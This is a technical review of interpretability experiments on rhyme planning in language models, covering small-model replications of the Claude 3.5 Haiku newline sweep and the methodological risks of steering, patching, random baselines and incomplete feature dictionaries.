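The studies differ on "a" and "an" for similar reasons. The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's test, which measured how often they chose the right article. *What's the plan?* measured whether steering made an article more or less common, so a model could show an effect while still making many mistakes. Its prompts also began with two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which showed the model both articles.

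## Does the Haiku position test give the same result in small open models?

Lindsey and colleagues found that swapping "rabbit" for "green" in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the rhyme only at the newline. In September 2026, Jacopin reported the same kind of position sweep on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In those models, the swap changed the rhyme only at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, and had no effect at the newline.

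### The models and the poems

Jacopin tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest Qwen3 models, using six public cross-layer transcoders. The main sweep uses five of them and covers seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The sixth, a Gemma transcoder with 2.5 million features, appears in the other tests.

Each prompt is a four-line poem without its last word. In the main Gemma example, the first two lines end in "night" and "light", the third ends in "about", and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words, injected a feature for "around", and repeated this at each token in turn.

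The first two lines are there because small models need help to rhyme. In an earlier study, Jacopin found that Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time when that line followed a couplet with a different rhyme.

Jacopin found the features with the decoder scan described earlier, so all of them promote a word directly.

### One position, at the end of the prompt

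In six of the seven combinations, the injected word became most likely when Jacopin intervened at the final token of the prompt. In the seventh, the best position was one token earlier. The size of the effect varied enormously:

| Model | Features in the transcoder | Highest probability of the injected word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | .85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | .48 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | .009 |
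| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, two rhymes each | 20,000 per layer | .000005 or less |

Only the first two would noticeably change the text. In the last four combinations, the model would almost never write the injected word.

A larger set of sweeps, covering 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected feature on Gemma and Llama, gave the same result. Jacopin called an effect detectable if injecting the feature at the best position made the target word at least ten times as likely as injecting it at the median position. This was true of 247 pairings, and in all of them the best position was the final token. The word reached a probability of 0.1 in only 28 pairings. Intervening at a newline never raised the word's probability to more than 3.3 times its value at the median position.

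The differences in effect size are weak evidence of how well each model plans, because they depend heavily on the choice of feature. In one Qwen3 0.6B combination, steering with a feature for the whole rhyme group made the injected word 3.5 times as likely as without steering. When Jacopin used the feature closest to the target word instead, the injected word became 33,860 times as likely as without steering. For another rhyme, the broader feature worked three times better than the specific one. The best steering strength also ranged from 1 to 25. Lindsey and colleagues used one hand-picked "green" feature for their sweep, so their result could also depend on that choice.

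### Why the last position has an advantage

The pattern in the seven combinations would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 million, assuming every position is equally likely to rank first. Reviewers of an earlier version of the study pointed out that the positions are not equal. A change at the last position goes directly into the vector from which the model predicts the next word, while a change anywhere else must first pass through attention, which usually carries over only part of it.

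We can show the consequence with the earlier toy model, in which attention halves what it copies from the newline, by adding a third axis for "lamp", a word that plays no part in the poem. The value on this axis starts at 0, and the logit for "lamp" is twice the value at the last position, as for the other two words.

| Change | Made at the newline | Made at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Swap "rabbit" for "green" | "green" .72 | "green" .95 |
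| Inject "lamp" at 2 | "lamp" .40 | "lamp" .83 |

In the second row, "rabbit", "habit" and "green" contribute 7.39, 2.72 and 1 to the total, as before. Injecting "lamp" at the newline gives it a logit of 2, which adds 7.39, or 40% of the new total. Injecting it at the last position gives it a logit of 4, which adds 54.6, or 83% of the new total.

Both sweeps peak at the last position, although this toy model takes its rhyme from the newline and has no plan involving a lamp. A peak there would appear whether or not a model plans, so it isn't evidence either way.

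The flat part of the sweep is more informative. A change at the newline still has a large effect in the toy model but almost none in Jacopin's models. Haiku shows the reverse pattern, which the advantage of the last position can't explain.

### What random features can and cannot do

To separate the effect of the position from that of the feature, Jacopin repeated each of the three combinations with the largest effects, replacing the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer and ten random directions of the same length.

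With the random features, the probability of the target word stayed below .00007 in all 60 cases, compared with .85, .48 and .009 for the real features. The random features did raise the probability of the words most associated with them, but never above .003. They also worked best at the final token, and none had any effect at a newline. So the effect occurs in the same place whichever feature is used, and only its strength varies.

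Jacopin had planned to count a control as passed if no random feature made the target more than ten times as likely. Only Gemma met this standard. For common words such as "that" and "myself", many random features raised the probability 10 to 200 times, because almost any intervention at the end of a prompt makes frequent words more likely. Jacopin therefore switched to absolute probabilities after seeing the results, and disclosed the change.

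Another control used two altered versions of Gemma, one with random weights and one with the trained weights shuffled. The same features made the target at most 3.5 times as likely with random weights and at most 99 times as likely with shuffled weights, compared with about ten million times in the trained model. The procedure therefore can't produce a strong effect in a model that has learned nothing.

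### Suppressing features that were not active

Jacopin also found that none of the features in the swap were already active at the final token in any of the seven combinations. Setting inactive features to negative values pushed the model away from the natural rhyme, but it didn't remove any contribution from those features. The experiment in effect injected a direction for the new rhyme and another against the old one.

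The second push sometimes made a large difference. When Jacopin repeated three of the Qwen3 tests with injection alone, one kept 96% of the effect, another about a third, and the last a fourteenth.

The small-model sweeps therefore contain no real equivalent of suppressing Haiku's active "rabbit" features. The nearest case is in Qwen3 1.7B, where two features for the natural rhyme were weakly active at newlines. Setting them to negative values there did not help produce the injected word at any of the eight strengths Jacopin tried.

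A decoder scan carries this risk because it ignores the prompt. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) defines a feature's input score as the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among the tokens it promotes. A feature with a low score can promote "about" but activate on quite different words.

### Letting the model write the whole line

In a second experiment, Jacopin gave the models something to plan by ending the prompt at the newline after the third line and letting them write the entire fourth line. Jacopin intervened at that newline, which was now also the last token of the prompt and so had the advantage it had lacked in the first experiment.

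The test used the two Gemma transcoders, the Llama transcoder and the 16,000-feature Qwen3 transcoder. Jacopin sampled 60 lines under each of four conditions (no intervention, suppression only, injection only, and both) and repeated this for several prompts and random seeds, for a total of 8,640 lines.

With the smaller Gemma transcoder, steering made "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and it was never the first word without steering. Most lines still rhymed as the poem required, such as "Around the beach he soon found out".

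| Model and transcoder | Injected word | Lines that open with it | Lines that end in its rhyme | Same rhyme without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | around | 703 of 720 | 38 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | can | 366 of 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | that | 470 of 540 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | myself | 1 of 180 | 2 | 0 |

The intervention clearly changed what Gemma and Llama wrote, so the rhyme can't have stayed the same just because the intervention was too weak. These features affect whichever word comes next, such as the first word of a line, so they change the rhyme only when it is the next word.

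Jacopin also kept a line's wording fixed, intervened at each position in turn, and measured the probability of the injected word in the final slot. In all 36 runs, that probability was highest when the intervention was inside the line, not at the newline. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, the median probability was .88 at the best position and .00007 at the newline.

The test would have detected new rhymes if they appeared in at least 1.3% of lines for one Gemma transcoder and 6.1% for the other, with the thresholds for Llama and Qwen3 in between. In Haiku, the injected word ended the line 70% of the time in a test on 25 poems, so an effect that large would have been obvious here.

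The two tests injected different kinds of features, though. Jacopin's features promote their words immediately, which Haiku's "green" feature does not seem to do. "Can" and "that" are also awkward choices because, unlike "rabbit" and "green", they start a line far more naturally than they end one. The scoring partly makes up for this by counting any word with the right rhyme, such as "hat" for "that". The experiment therefore shows only that this type of feature cannot create a plan at the newline, not that there is no plan to change.

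### A score that the injected word can satisfy

With the smaller Gemma transcoder, steering seemed to raise the number of lines with the new rhyme from 21 to 38. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But a line counts as a success if its last word rhymes with "around", and "around" itself counts as a rhyme, so a model can succeed by repeating the injected word without having planned anything.

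Jacopin recounted the lines under stricter rules. Three of the six versions show the pattern:

| Lines that count as a new rhyme | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Any line that ends in the "-ound" rhyme | 21 | 38 |
| Only if the last word is not "around" itself | 17 | 23 |
| Only if "around" appears nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

Without the lines that end in "around", the remaining difference could easily be chance. Under the strictest rule, the result reverses, and unsteered lines have the new rhyme more often. This can happen because "about" and "around" share a vowel, and the model sometimes wrote lines like "Her father was nowhere to be found" without steering.

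The reversal is not enough to support Jacopin's conclusion that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. "Around" appears in 703 of the 720 steered lines, so the strictest rule leaves only 17 that could count. Without steering, 17 of the 715 eligible lines (2.4%) had the rhyme. At that rate, we would expect 0.4 rhymes among the 17 remaining steered lines, so finding none is unsurprising.

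The middle row is the fairest comparison, and it shows no clear effect in either direction. It is imperfect because a line that opens with "Around" may lead to "found" or "ground" through its wording. Jacopin did the recount after seeing the data and labels it exploratory.

### Is there anything at the newline to change?

The sweeps test only the features that Jacopin chose to inject or suppress. To look for others, Jacopin listed every feature active at the newlines and counted those that promote words with the coming rhyme. If the model stored its rhyme at newlines, such features should be more common there than at words in the middle of a line.

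These features were not more common at the newlines than at the comparison words. In Gemma, they made up 0% of the active features at the newlines and 0.28% at the comparison words. In Llama, the figures were 1.02% and 2.06%. In the Qwen3 combinations, the percentages were nearly the same at every position.

This census is weaker evidence than the sweeps. It covers one prompt per combination, and the Gemma and Llama transcoders have only 179 to 390 active features per position, so 0.28% is about one feature. Like the decoder scan, it also misses features that promote rhyming words only indirectly.

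### Replacing the whole newline vector

Jacopin's last experiment avoids these problems by not using a transcoder. It patches activations between two poems that are identical except for the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each. At the newline after the third line, it replaces the first poem's activation vector with the second poem's at every layer, and the model then writes the fourth line.

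The poems differ in only one word, so the patch can transfer little besides that word and its rhyme. The vectors at the newline did differ, with a cosine similarity as low as .925 (identical directions would give 1), so they hold some information about the word before the newline.

With the patch, Gemma 2 2B used the second poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it, a difference that could be chance. The model rhymes unreliably and kept the original rhyme in only about 30% of lines, but a patch that fully transferred the rhyme should still have produced the second poem's rhyme in several hundred lines. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%.

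The patch did have one small effect at the start of the line. The model opened with the last word of the second poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. As in the whole-line test, the newline influenced the next word but not the rhyme.

Jacopin also ran several checks on the procedure. Replacing a vector with its own copy changed nothing, as it should. Patching a position before the poems diverge also changed nothing, though an earlier version of the code had failed this check because of a bug. Patching from a poem with the same rhyme had no clear effect.

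A patch at the last word of the third line would have been a useful addition, because it would show how large an effect this setup can produce when it hits the right place. *Where's the Plan?* includes such a comparison, and the table gives the share of lines that took the new rhyme in its smallest models:

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
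| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |

The Llama and Gemma rows support Jacopin's result, since patching can clearly change the rhyme in such small models, but not when done at the newline. Testing models this small has limits, though. Neither patch had much effect on Qwen3 0.6B, perhaps because the model seldom rhymes at all.

Jacopin could run the patching test only on Gemma. The test needs poems in which the third line introduces a new rhyme, and Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on such poems.

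### From replication to partial replication

Jacopin at first called the same kind of result a successful replication. The *Roadmap* (2026) for candle-mi, Jacopin's interpretability software, mentions "two successful replications" of the Haiku sweep. In April 2026, Jacopin presented the first independent replication, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, of what the paper called planning-site localization.

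The sweeps in that paper also peaked at the end of the prompt. Jacopin called this position the planning site and noted that Haiku's was at the newline, but treated the difference as a shorter gap between the decision and the word. However, the prompt ended right before the rhyme, so there was no gap. The sharp peak looked like the one in Haiku's sweep, but it didn't show that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance.

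The paper uses "planning site" for two positions in the Gemma prompt, token 31 in the sweep and token 23 in an experiment on attention. Token 23 appears to be "about", the last word of the third line. The attention results therefore concern how the model attends back to the word it has to rhyme with, and do not explain the peak at the end of the prompt.

Some of the comparisons with Haiku were also misleading. The paper compared Haiku's 70% with 52% for Gemma and 78% for Llama. The Haiku figure is the share of altered poems that ended in the injected word, while the other two are the probabilities from the best intervention on each model. An appendix also compared the 70% with the share of sweeps that peaked at the final token, but Lindsey and colleagues did not report such a share.

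In July 2026, Jacopin revised the paper and added a note with six corrections. Jacopin now claims to have replicated only the finding that the intervention works at a single position. Jacopin had also claimed, based on a comparison of only two models, that planning requires more than 16 layers, and now calls this a hypothesis.

An error had made the original interpretation look stronger. Jacopin's code fed the encoder the residual stream from after the MLP, but the transcoder was trained on the stream from before it. With the wrong input, three rhyme features had activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 at the final token of the Gemma prompt, but with the right input all three were exactly 0. The error didn't affect the steering results, because injecting a feature uses only its decoder. It therefore went unnoticed until Jacopin checked whether the transcoder could reconstruct the MLP's output.

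An early version of the September study concluded that the small models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin enlarged the whole-line test, added the patching experiment, and now states only that the tests did not find a plan at the newline.

### Scale, a hidden plan or improvisation

Jacopin considers three explanations for the difference from Haiku. The simplest is that the models are too small. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger, though Anthropic has not published Haiku's size. Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning increases with scale in Qwen-3.

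Size can't be the whole explanation, however, because Gemma 2 9B uses the newline for its rhymes and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B hardly does. A model may need to be a certain size to use the newline, but something else, perhaps its training or architecture, must determine whether it does.

A second possibility is that the small models have a plan at the newline in a form that the transcoders miss. This was a serious objection to the sweeps and the census, but the patching experiment largely resolves it for Gemma 2 2B, because replacing the newline's whole vector replaces any plan stored there, whatever its form. For Jacopin's other three models, the best evidence is the patching in *Where's the Plan?*, which used only five pairs of prompts.

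The third explanation, improvisation, fits all of Jacopin's results, but so does late retrieval, in which the model retrieves the rhyme sound a few words before the end of the line. The main sweeps can't separate the two because the prompt stops one word before the rhyme. The steering tests on 23 models give some reason to prefer late retrieval, since even models with 1 billion parameters chose words that made the rhyme somewhat more likely.

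Jacopin proposes looking for the smallest model that reproduces the full Haiku result, including features for the planned word that are active at the newline. Gemma 2 9B is a good place to start because it is the smallest model known to use the newline for its rhymes, and it has at least one feature for a rhyme sound that is active there.

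## Can the intervention itself produce the effect?

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "rabbit" feature with a "green" feature at the newline, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line that ended in "green". The obvious explanation is that the newline holds the model's plan, but the new line could also be partly a response to the intervention itself, which put Haiku into a state that ordinary text might never produce. An intervention can mislead in this way for several reasons, and each requires a different control.

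### Pushing features past their normal range

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering strengths as ad hoc. Strong steering is meant to make up for the parts of a mechanism that an intervention misses. One such part is the reconstruction error, whose normalised average is 11.5% for the largest CLT of their 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku's.

Suppose the chosen features carry a share s of the "rabbit" signal at the newline, and the rest sits in the reconstruction error or in overlooked features. If researchers multiply the chosen features by m, the remaining signal is

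ms + (1 − s)

This is zero when m = −(1 − s)/s. If the features carry half the signal, m is −1, and if they carry a quarter, m is −3. A published multiplier therefore implies a share, assuming the researchers pushed just far enough to remove the old signal:

| Experiment | Multiplier for old features | Implied share of the signal | Multiplier for new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym, 18-layer model, usual setting | −1 | 50% | None injected |
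| Acronym, one weak group of features | −5 | 17% | None injected |
| Rhymes, Qwen-3 | −3 | 25% | 7 |
| State capitals, Gemma 2 2B | −4 | 20% | 10 |
| Synonym instead of antonym, Haiku | Not given | Unknown | 6 |

A low share is plausible for the group that needed −5, because it contained only one feature while a similar group contained six. The shares in the other experiments could easily be higher than the table implies. For example, if the rhyme features in Qwen-3 carried half the signal, a multiplier of −3 would change the total signal from 1 to −1, making it as strong as the original but against the old rhyme.

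Pushing a signal outside its natural range can activate parts of the network that ordinary text leaves idle. For example, a neuron in a later layer might become active only when the "rabbit" signal falls below −3. If the signal normally stays between 0 and 2, the neuron never affects the model's writing, but an intervention that pushes the signal below −3 activates it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influences behaviour under an intervention. The paper also points out that leaving the natural range can be harmless.

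The best control is to test a range of strengths and mark which occur naturally. In the synonym experiment, Haiku began to give synonyms at about 4 times the natural activation in all three languages. For the couplet, researchers could measure how active the "green" feature is in poems where the model ends a line in "green" without intervention. If an injection within that range also changes the ending, unusual strength can't be the cause. There is already some evidence of this kind for Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scaled their edited newline vector to its original length, and the model still switched to "mouse".

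### Predictions that cannot fail

Constrained patching guarantees the direct effects that an attribution graph predicts within the fixed range of layers, so only effects in later layers can test the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues identify two reasons a graph's predictions can fail beyond the fixed range. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a real effect, or the graph may show a chain of steps that doesn't exist in the model. They call the second problem mechanistic unfaithfulness.

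A dictionary can wrongly predict the effect of an intervention even if it reproduces the model's activations perfectly. Suppose two signals always occur together in the training texts and the model uses only the first. A dictionary that uses the second would give the same output on all those texts, but it would be wrong about what happens when a researcher changes only one of the signals.

Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example involving Copenhagen and Denmark. Per-layer transcoders show features for the city activating a feature for the country, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps, so its graph contains no such loop. If the model does have one, the graph is wrong about the mechanism even though it gives the right answer.

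Researchers measured this problem by making the same interventions in the 18-layer model and in the stand-in model that its graphs describe. They changed upstream features, or added random directions or features' encoder vectors, and compared the resulting changes in later activations. One layer after the intervention, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the stand-in's error at that layer came from the direction of the response rather than its size.

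Over later layers, the direction became gradually less accurate and the size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Long routes through a graph are therefore less reliable than single steps. The correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that test used constrained patching over three layers, which guaranteed some of the agreement between neighbouring features.

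Checking the model's actual output avoids the guaranteed agreement, but it doesn't remove the bias from choosing the range of layers with the largest effect. Researchers could remove this bias by choosing the range on one set of poems and measuring the effect on another.

### A route the model does not normally use

Even a change of normal size can work through an idle part of the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch one direction in the activations and leave the rest alone. If v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

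h′ = h + (v·h_other − v·h) v

where h_other comes from a run on another input. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, and we patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch took the difference between the two runs in the first unit and added part of it to the second. Replacing both of those units completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

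Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as one that says Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The researchers trained a direction to change the model's answer from Mary to John. In the MLP of layer 8, patching this direction removed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' logits, but patching the MLP's entire activation widened the gap by 8%.

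They expect the problem to be common in MLPs. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions don't affect what it writes. A search can combine one of these dimensions with a normally idle direction that can affect the output. Patching is less prone to the problem in the residual stream, where both the trained direction (140.7%) and the whole vector (123.6%) worked well.

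In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions. One of Makelov and colleagues' tests removes the part of a direction that does not affect the next step and checks whether the effect survives. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues apply this test to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject a genuine direction.

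Their result depends on leaving the readable part shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output does reach 5, but it also reaches 5 with the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network.

The trained MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, but the reply seems too dismissive in treating this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit gap averaged about 3.5, which means the odds in favour of the right name were roughly 33 to 1, and the patch reduced them to between 6 and 7 to 1. This is a large effect for one direction in an MLP that contributes almost nothing as a whole.

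Injecting a sparse feature is more likely to produce the effect artificially than ablating one. An injected feature was inactive at that position, so the model may have no normal use for it there. Setting an active feature to zero is less risky because most features are inactive most of the time.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a general way to recognise inflated effects. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) change the output by 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the true change of 4.

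They then tested whether such excesses come from the model or from the method used to choose the direction. In one case, they trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B to reverse the model's verdict on a film review. Patching this direction just before the output had three times the effect of patching the whole vector. Across fourteen models, most of the excess at this point disappeared when they trained directions to match the whole vector's effect instead of to produce the largest possible effect, so the excess came mainly from the training objective.

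Sparse features are less vulnerable in one respect, because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, not to have a large effect on the output. Steering vectors computed from averages aren't optimized for a large effect either. But researchers often select for large effects by hand when they choose the features, multipliers and layers that work best.

The control is to replace the whole vector at the same position. *Where's the Plan?* makes this comparison at the newline in Gemma 3 27B. Steering produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines, while replacing the whole vector at the best single layer did so in 63%. Some of steering's effect may therefore come from its multiplier of 1.5, although differences between the prompts could also contribute. The conclusion that the newline influences the rhyme still holds, because 63% is a large effect.

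Another control tests whether an intervention uses the model's normal pathways. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models that were inactive on every benchmark prompt. When Liu trained directions to change the models' answers on a gender task, 81% to 100% of the successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. This shows that a search for large effects can exploit hidden pathways, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary models.

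Liu's test limits later units to the values they take in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. For the couplet, researchers could record those values while Haiku writes lines that naturally end in "green", then inject "green" at the newline while keeping later units within the recorded range. If the line still ended in "green", the intervention could work without a hidden pathway.

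### Injecting a word or mentioning it

The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected is also active when the word "green" appears in a text. Injecting it might have the same effect as adding the word to the prompt. A model is more likely to write about green things when "green" has just appeared in its prompt, whether or not it stores plans at the newline.

A mention of the word should make it more likely throughout the line, not just at the end. The published examples can't rule this out, because a line had to end in the planned word to count as a success. The 70% success rate across 25 poems is better evidence, and it would be more informative if we knew how many of the remaining lines contained the injected word elsewhere.

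The position sweep is also evidence against the explanation that the injection merely acts like a mention of the word. A word in the first line can influence the second, but injecting "green" in the first line had no effect. However, "rabbit" was probably still active at the newline in those cases, and a mention might have been too weak to override it.

A direct control would be to put the word itself in the prompt. Researchers could title the poem "Green", or add the word just before the second line, and count how often the line ends in it. They could then repeat the count while suppressing the original planned words, so that this test starts from the same state as the injection test. If a written mention worked as well as the injection, the 70% would be weak evidence of planning.

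Suppressing "rabbit" in the carrot couplet avoids part of this problem because the word isn't in the prompt. However, the carrot could still activate "rabbit" features through association alone. The "habit" features are more convincing in this respect because their clearest link to the first line is the rhyme. A habit has little to do with a carrot, although "had to grab it" might suggest a habit.

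### Findings from a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found that activity in parts of its brain predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed by chance.

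*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and uses "dead salmon" for cases where a method finds an explanation in a system that cannot contain one. Its example is an older language model, BERT, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found components that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe could also predict this with some accuracy.

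Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still preserves information about its input words, and some words are more common in positive reviews. This is another reason decoding a rhyme from a model's activations doesn't show that the model planned it.

Interventions do not fully solve the problem. The paper cites studies in which causal methods produced explanations for random networks, and others in which several incompatible explanations fitted the same behaviour. It attributes this partly to overdetermination, where each of several pathways can produce the result on its own. A successful intervention on one pathway therefore doesn't show that this pathway is the only one or the most important one.

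The paper recommends repeating each analysis on altered networks. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only one block, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained version of the model. If the real model gives a stronger result than all 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under .05. Jacopin's tests on randomised and shuffled versions of Gemma follow this advice, but use only one version of each.

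A partly trained model that writes fluently but cannot yet rhyme would be a harder test for the couplet than a network with random weights, which can't write a fluent line that leads to "green". If an injection at the newline also made the partly trained model end its lines in "green", the effect would not depend on a mechanism for planning rhymes.

### Trained features against random ones

Random baselines can also test the feature dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automated methods rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature in its computation.

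Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders from a trained Pythia model did significantly better than those from a random model on most tests that score features against known concepts. In one exception, the random model's autoencoders scored higher on a test of whether removing a concept's features affects only the probe for that concept.

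In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They kept the encoder or decoder at its random starting values, or let each decoder vector move only a limited distance from its start. Their best baselines came close to ordinary sparse autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

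The editing test is the most relevant to planning. It transfers features from a word such as "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Similar scores suggest that an edit can succeed even if the dictionary hasn't found the model's own features.

But the best baseline was only partly random, because training could change its decoder vectors as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B is nearly perpendicular to any particular concept, but this limit still lets it turn far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. When the decoder vectors were fixed, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, so learning the directions did help.

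The test also used a trained mask to select which of 73,728 features to transfer. Training the mask can find a useful combination of features even when the individual features are poor, whereas in a planning test researchers usually change a few features that they chose by their labels. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders and do not claim that their numbers apply to transcoders.

Researchers could run the same check on a planning test by training a transcoder with fixed random decoder vectors, looking for "rabbit" features at the newline, and repeating the swap. If the swap worked equally well, the original experiment would still show that the newline affects the rhyme, but not that the trained dictionary had found the model's own representation of "rabbit".

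## What does it mean when an intervention changes nothing?

When Jacopin swapped rhyme features at the newline in four small models, the rhyme stayed the same. We would expect this if those models stored no plan there. We would also expect it if the plan lay outside the features Jacopin changed, if the models recovered the rhyme in some other way, or if the samples were too small to show the effect. Researchers can test for each of these explanations.

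### A plan outside the dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of their poems, perhaps because the dictionary lacked such features for the rest. Two scores measure how much of a model's computation a dictionary misses, which an attribution graph represents as error nodes. Error nodes have no inputs, so any influence on the output traces back to either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share that traces back to tokens. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

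*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports both scores for a recent kind of transcoder, on prompts chosen so that the next token is not trivial to predict. *CLT-Forge* (2026) gives approximate figures for transcoders on two small open models. The figures from Ameisen and colleagues are for a single example prompt.

| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | .37 | .78 |
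| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | .61 | .80 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | .62 | .90 |
| *CLT-Forge*, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about .8 | .95 |

The rows use different models and prompts, so we can't use them to rank the methods. But they show why a high completeness score can be misleading. If 90% of the input at each step comes from features or tokens and the rest comes from errors, a five-step path avoids errors only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. A plan that reaches the last word through several steps can easily pass through an error.

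Even the replacement score overstates how closely the stand-in matches the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* groups the score with measures of reconstruction, and separately tests whether the stand-in makes the same predictions as the model when it runs on its own. With the largest dictionary for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, the predictions matched in only half the cases.

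A dictionary can also fail almost completely on some prompts without the average showing it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused. A poem with unusual spelling or vocabulary might cause the same problem.

Some plans may not be in the MLPs. In Gemma 3 27B, attention heads copy the rhyme to the newline, so an intervention on transcoder features at the newline might do nothing, even though replacing the whole vector there changes the rhyme in most lines.

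Replacing the whole vector shows whether a position matters, and splitting the replacement into parts can show what the dictionary missed. Suppose two poems differ only in the last word of the first line. The token at the newline is the same in both, so the difference between their residual streams there is

Δh = Δ(features) + Δ(errors) + Δ(attention outputs)

with each term summed over the layers so far. Researchers could add each part separately to the first poem's newline and count how often the second poem's rhyme appears. If the errors alone change the rhyme, the dictionary has missed the plan. If only the attention outputs do, a better transcoder would not help.

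An easier check is to repeat the test with a different feature dictionary, such as another transcoder. In Jacopin's tests on Qwen3 0.6B, the injected word became more than a thousand times as likely with one transcoder as with another. The choice of rhymes and features may explain part of this gap, but a study using only the weaker transcoder would have found almost no effect.

### One word, many features

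A dictionary, especially a large one, can also divide a concept among several features, so adding features to reduce the reconstruction error can make this problem worse. Ameisen and colleagues mention a related problem, absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The general feature might then represent "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", and removing it would have no effect on a sentence about New York.

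The toy model from earlier shows how much a split can hide. Suppose four features at the newline each contribute 0.5 to the "rabbit" signal of 2:

| Change at the newline | Signal left | Probability of "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | .67 |
| Ablate one feature | 1.5 | .55 |
| Suppress one feature to −1 times its value | 1 | .42 |
| Ablate all four | 0 | .21 |

Ablating one feature lowers the probability of "rabbit" but leaves it the most likely word, so greedy output would not change. Measuring the probability would reveal the drop. Ablating the features one after another would also show whether the effect builds up.

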